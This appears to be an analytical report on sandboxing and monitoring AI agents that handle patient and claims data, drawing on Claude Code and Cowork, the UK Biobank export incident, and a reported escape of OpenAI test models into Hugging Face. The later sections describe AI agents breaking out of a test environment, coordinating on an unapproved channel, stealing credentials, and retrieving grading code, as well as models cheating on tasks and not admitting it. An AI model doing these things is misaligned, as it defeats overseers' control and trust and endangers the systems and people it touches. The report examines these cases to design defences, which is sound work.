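The 84% figure measures the drop in permission requests. Suppose a claims analyst used to get 100 requests a day and now gets 16. The analyst has more time for each one, which probably helps. But the agent presumably still takes most of the other 84 actions, now without asking. One of them might be a command that reads a file of patients' names elsewhere on the disk, which Claude Code's sandbox allows. The analyst used to have at least a slim chance of noticing that command. The sandbox should still stop the agent from sending the names to an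 unlisted address, but Anthropic doesn't report how often it has blocked such attempts.

Experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from judging each step to stepping in when the agent goes off course. This may well be better supervision than approving every step, but it depends on the user noticing problems, which Anthropic expects to get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

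Interrupting an agent also works better against damage than against disclosure. A user who stops an agent halfway through deleting a folder saves the remaining files, but stopping an agent that has just sent a patient's record to the model provider in a prompt doesn't get the record back.

### The monitoring gap in Claude Cowork

Many companies monitor their computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on each machine and reports suspicious activity as it happens. Corporate security teams evaluating Claude Cowork noticed that this software could detect a hypervisor process on the host but none of the programs running inside the guest.

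As a partial remedy, Anthropic lets administrators export event logs. If a hospital collects them at midnight and an agent starts sending out records at 9 a.m., staff may not find out for 15 hours, by which time the agent could have finished.

Anthropic moved local tool servers, which connect Claude to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine partly because programs inside it were hard to audit. A company's EDR software should be able to monitor the relocated servers like any other program, but the virtual machine no longer limits what they do, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow. Cloud sessions, now the default, run the agent's commands off the monitored computer, so the customer depends on the records Anthropic supplies.

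HIPAA's logging requirement has no exception for activity inside a sandbox, but it doesn't specifically require live monitoring. Exported logs may therefore be enough if they are complete and somebody reads them.

The gap is more serious after a suspected leak. Under HIPAA's breach rules, an organisation has to treat an unpermitted disclosure as a breach unless it can show a low probability that the records were compromised. An insurer that can't tell which claims its agent opened will struggle to show this for any claim. In the physiotherapy study, an incident that affected 12 claims could lead the insurer to notify the patients in all 60,000.

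The insurer can reduce this problem by collecting evidence outside the guest:

- The claims database can log every query from the agent's account, if the agent has an account of its own.
- A broker can log which claims it returned.
- The network proxy can log destinations and the amount of data sent.

As long as these logs are stored on other machines, a program that gained administrator rights in the virtual machine couldn't alter them. Mounted folders are harder to audit. If staff copy 200 claims into one, the host may have no record of which files the agent opened, so the insurer should assume the agent opened all of them.

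Staff can measure the delay in their own monitoring by having the agent open an invented claim and timing how long the security team takes to notice. Asking the agent what it did is no substitute. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught every model it tested cheating at least occasionally on cybersecurity tasks, and that the models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards.

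### The UK Biobank incident

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. Researchers around the world use its cloud platform to analyse de-identified records, which omit names, addresses and NHS numbers. On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed the charity to report that someone was offering participants' data for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's consumer marketplace in China. The charity published its Oversight Committee's report on the incident in June (UK Biobank, 2026).

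Staff reviewed more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download, but three appeared to offer individual participants' records. At least one of those datasets seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers, according to Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*. Alibaba removed the listings. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, although a contractor working for the charity obtained an extract from one seller.

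The report attributes the exports to people using accounts that UK Biobank had approved, not to AI agents. In two cases, the lead researcher said that someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. One unregistered user was a postgraduate researcher and the other was a temporary employee.

The remaining case is still unexplained. The participant identifiers in the seller's screenshot belonged to one hospital's project, but the dataset the hospital then obtained from the seller came from a different project. UK Biobank has had little opportunity to verify any of these accounts independently.

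### How the data left the platform

Until 2024, approved researchers could download most of UK Biobank's data and analyse it on their own computers. By the end of August 2024, UK Biobank had marked all the data files it supplied on its platform as non-downloadable. Researchers could still take out their own results, which they need for publication.

That exception was the weakness, because nobody checked the contents of files that researchers created and exported as results. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases the people involved modified tables of participants' records and then exported them. Its contract and policies prohibited this, and researchers had to complete training before getting access, but no technical control enforced the rule. The missing control was an output check, or airlock, which holds each outgoing file until a person or program confirms that it contains no individual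 records.

HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* notes that most secure environments for health data already check outputs, and that UK Biobank had fallen behind. The charity had difficulty because nearly 5,000 researchers use its platform each month, and it estimates that checking their files by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. UK Biobank had started buying an automated system two months before the listings came to light.

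Monitoring didn't stop the exports either. The company that runs the platform alerts UK Biobank to unusual downloads only after they happen. None of UK Biobank's controls for detecting public exposure of its data picked up the listings. The committee's independent risk adviser thought that UK Biobank might not have known about the sale without the anonymous email. Staff have since begun reviewing audit logs going back to mid-2024, but the logs may be incomplete.

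Tracing the data worked much better. Each participant has a different identifier in each project, so staff could match a screenshot of a few rows to the project that had received them. An insurer could do the same by giving each export of claims its own set of invented member numbers. If rows turned up elsewhere, staff would know which agent's folder to investigate.

### How far the repairs have got

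The committee made nine recommendations. The most relevant to isolation is to prevent any further download of participants' records, with manual output checks at first and automated ones later, and to consider controls on uploads. The committee also called for a review of how researchers get access, a dedicated security team, and audits to confirm that institutions have deleted old copies. Two others concern how quickly UK Biobank informs its board and participants. The charity took until May 7 to send emails and letters to about 425,000 people, many of whom had probably already heard the news.

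UK Biobank closed the platform on April 23 and initially told researchers to expect it back in early May. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a later announcement from the charity's chief executive, set out a phased reopening from September. Researchers would not be able to download anything at first, with manual checks of limited capacity following later in the year and automated checks by early 2027. In mid-September, researchers commenting under the announcement were still asking when they could return.

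On October 22 Collins wrote that an independent cybersecurity firm had confirmed the platform's security, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. The platform had been closed for more than six months when Caixin published its story on November 13. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a talk on the staged reopening for December 16, but doesn't say whether researchers have regained access.

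The automated checks may take longer than Collins suggested. Under the committee's detailed timetable, the component that decides which files may leave is due to be ready between April and June 2027. UK Biobank won't release newly linked health records, such as those from family doctors, until the agreed security measures are in place.

SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* calls the incident an attack, although the committee found that it did not involve outside hacking. The article lists two-factor login, 15-minute inactivity timeouts and limits on data transfers among the new safeguards. The login and timeout rules help against stolen passwords and unattended screens, but a researcher who lends a colleague an account can also share the login code. An output check applies no matter who is using the account.

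The committee expects that such an incident "should no longer be possible" once output checks are in place. That seems too confident, because a checker can miss individual records in a large results file, and the checks don't cover a photograph of the screen.

They also won't recover data that has already left. The committee counts about 1,500 institutions that had permission to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 that haven't confirmed deleting theirs. Researchers have also accidentally published participants' data along with the analysis code that journals ask them to share.

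### What transfers to agents

An agent could take data out by the route used in the UK Biobank incident, even without intending to sell it. The incident does not show how often agents leak data.

Agents routinely create new files from source files. Suppose the insurer's export rule blocks only the original file of 200 physiotherapy claims. If asked for supporting detail, the agent may copy all 200 claims into a spreadsheet and save that as its results. The rule would let the spreadsheet through. An effective check has to examine a file's contents, regardless of its name or who created it.

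In its guidance on publishing results, UK Biobank tells researchers to merge sparse categories, suppress very small counts, and round figures to a base of at least five. The insurer could apply these rules to the agent's table of refusals by billing code. If the table shows one refusal for a rare treatment, a reader who knows someone who had that treatment may be able to identify the patient. If the insurer hides that row, it must also leave it out of the total, because a reader who sees a total of 200 and visible rows that add up to 199 can work out the hidden count.

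Agents could also produce far more files than people can check. UK Biobank's estimate implies about one checker for every 60 researchers. If agents led each researcher to export five times as many files, the charity would need roughly 400 checkers instead of 80, assuming the work grew in proportion. This is a good reason to restrict an agent's output to a narrow format that a simple program can verify. UK Biobank intends to use AI to sort its files, but a model that reads an agent's report may follow instructions hidden in the text, so a fixed check on the format should come first.

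UK Biobank relied heavily on contracts, training and the threat of a ban, which can deter people and give institutions a reason to supervise their staff. An agent has no career to lose by breaking the rules, so a hospital shouldn't count a signed policy as a technical limit on what the agent can export.

The committee also warns that a model trained on participants' records might reproduce them when prompted, which supports UK LLC's ban on exporting models.

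### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a hacking challenge escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not completely isolated the environment, and the models got out through the vulnerable package proxy that GitLab described. According to OpenAI's initial account, reported by Axios, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the challenge. They used stolen credentials and further vulnerabilities to reach part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure.

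In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation awarded scores, not to steal the answers. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI separately reported that five agents had run commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code.

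This is weak evidence about ordinary office agents, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards against hacking for the test, and the task itself was hacking. A billing agent normally has its safeguards on and is working through denied claims.

The incident is more informative about the environment than about the agents. Reduced safeguards help explain why the agents attacked the boundary, but not why it failed. Any agent that can contact a faulty service may be able to exploit it, including a billing agent that follows instructions hidden in a letter.

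Agents could also pass regulated data through a shared service like the message board. If a hospital runs a separate agent for each department but lets all of them write to one shared service, patient records could move between departments without leaving the hospital's network, and a check on outgoing traffic would miss them. To prevent this, the hospital can give each agent its own copy of the service or make the shared one read-only.

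Axios also describes a more ordinary mistake at Xbow, a company whose agents look for security holes in clients' systems with permission. Xbow forgot to turn on its guardrails for a lab test, and the agent broke into a system, stole credentials, and used them to map a Slack workspace and probe Amazon cloud accounts. A hospital could just as easily forget a setting. The best protection is to configure the agent program not to start when a safeguard is off, which Claude Code allows for its sandbox.

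Guardrails on US frontier models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack, so it used GLM 5.2, an openly available Chinese model, instead. A hospital investigating a leak might face the same obstacle. It also has another reason to keep a local model ready, because the logs it needs to analyse may contain patient records.

### How common isolation is

None of these records shows how many organisations isolate their agents or how they configure the isolation. Anthropic's figures cover only users of its own product. *SideKernel* suggests that most people run coding agents without a sandbox, but this is anecdotal.

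Without those numbers, nobody can turn a count of incidents into a rate. Suppose 95% of all organisations used containers and 20 organisations reported leaks. We would expect 19 of those 20 to have used containers if containers made no difference, so a count of 19 would not be evidence that containers make leaks more likely.

A survey could supply the missing figure, but its value would depend on the wording and the sample. A company whose container mounts the entire home folder and allows any connection could still answer yes to "Do you run agents in a sandbox?" It would be more useful to ask which folders the agent can read, which addresses it can contact, and whether it holds a password for a live system. A security vendor that surveys its own customers will mostly hear from organisations that already spend money on security. A public body could instead draw a random sample from a register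 of hospitals or insurers.

Even careful respondents can be wrong about their own systems. For 37 days, an empty allowlist in Claude Code permitted all traffic, and an administrator who had set one would have reported in good faith that it blocked every connection. The survey should therefore ask respondents to have the agent try to connect to an address that is not on the allowlist, and to report the result along with the setting.
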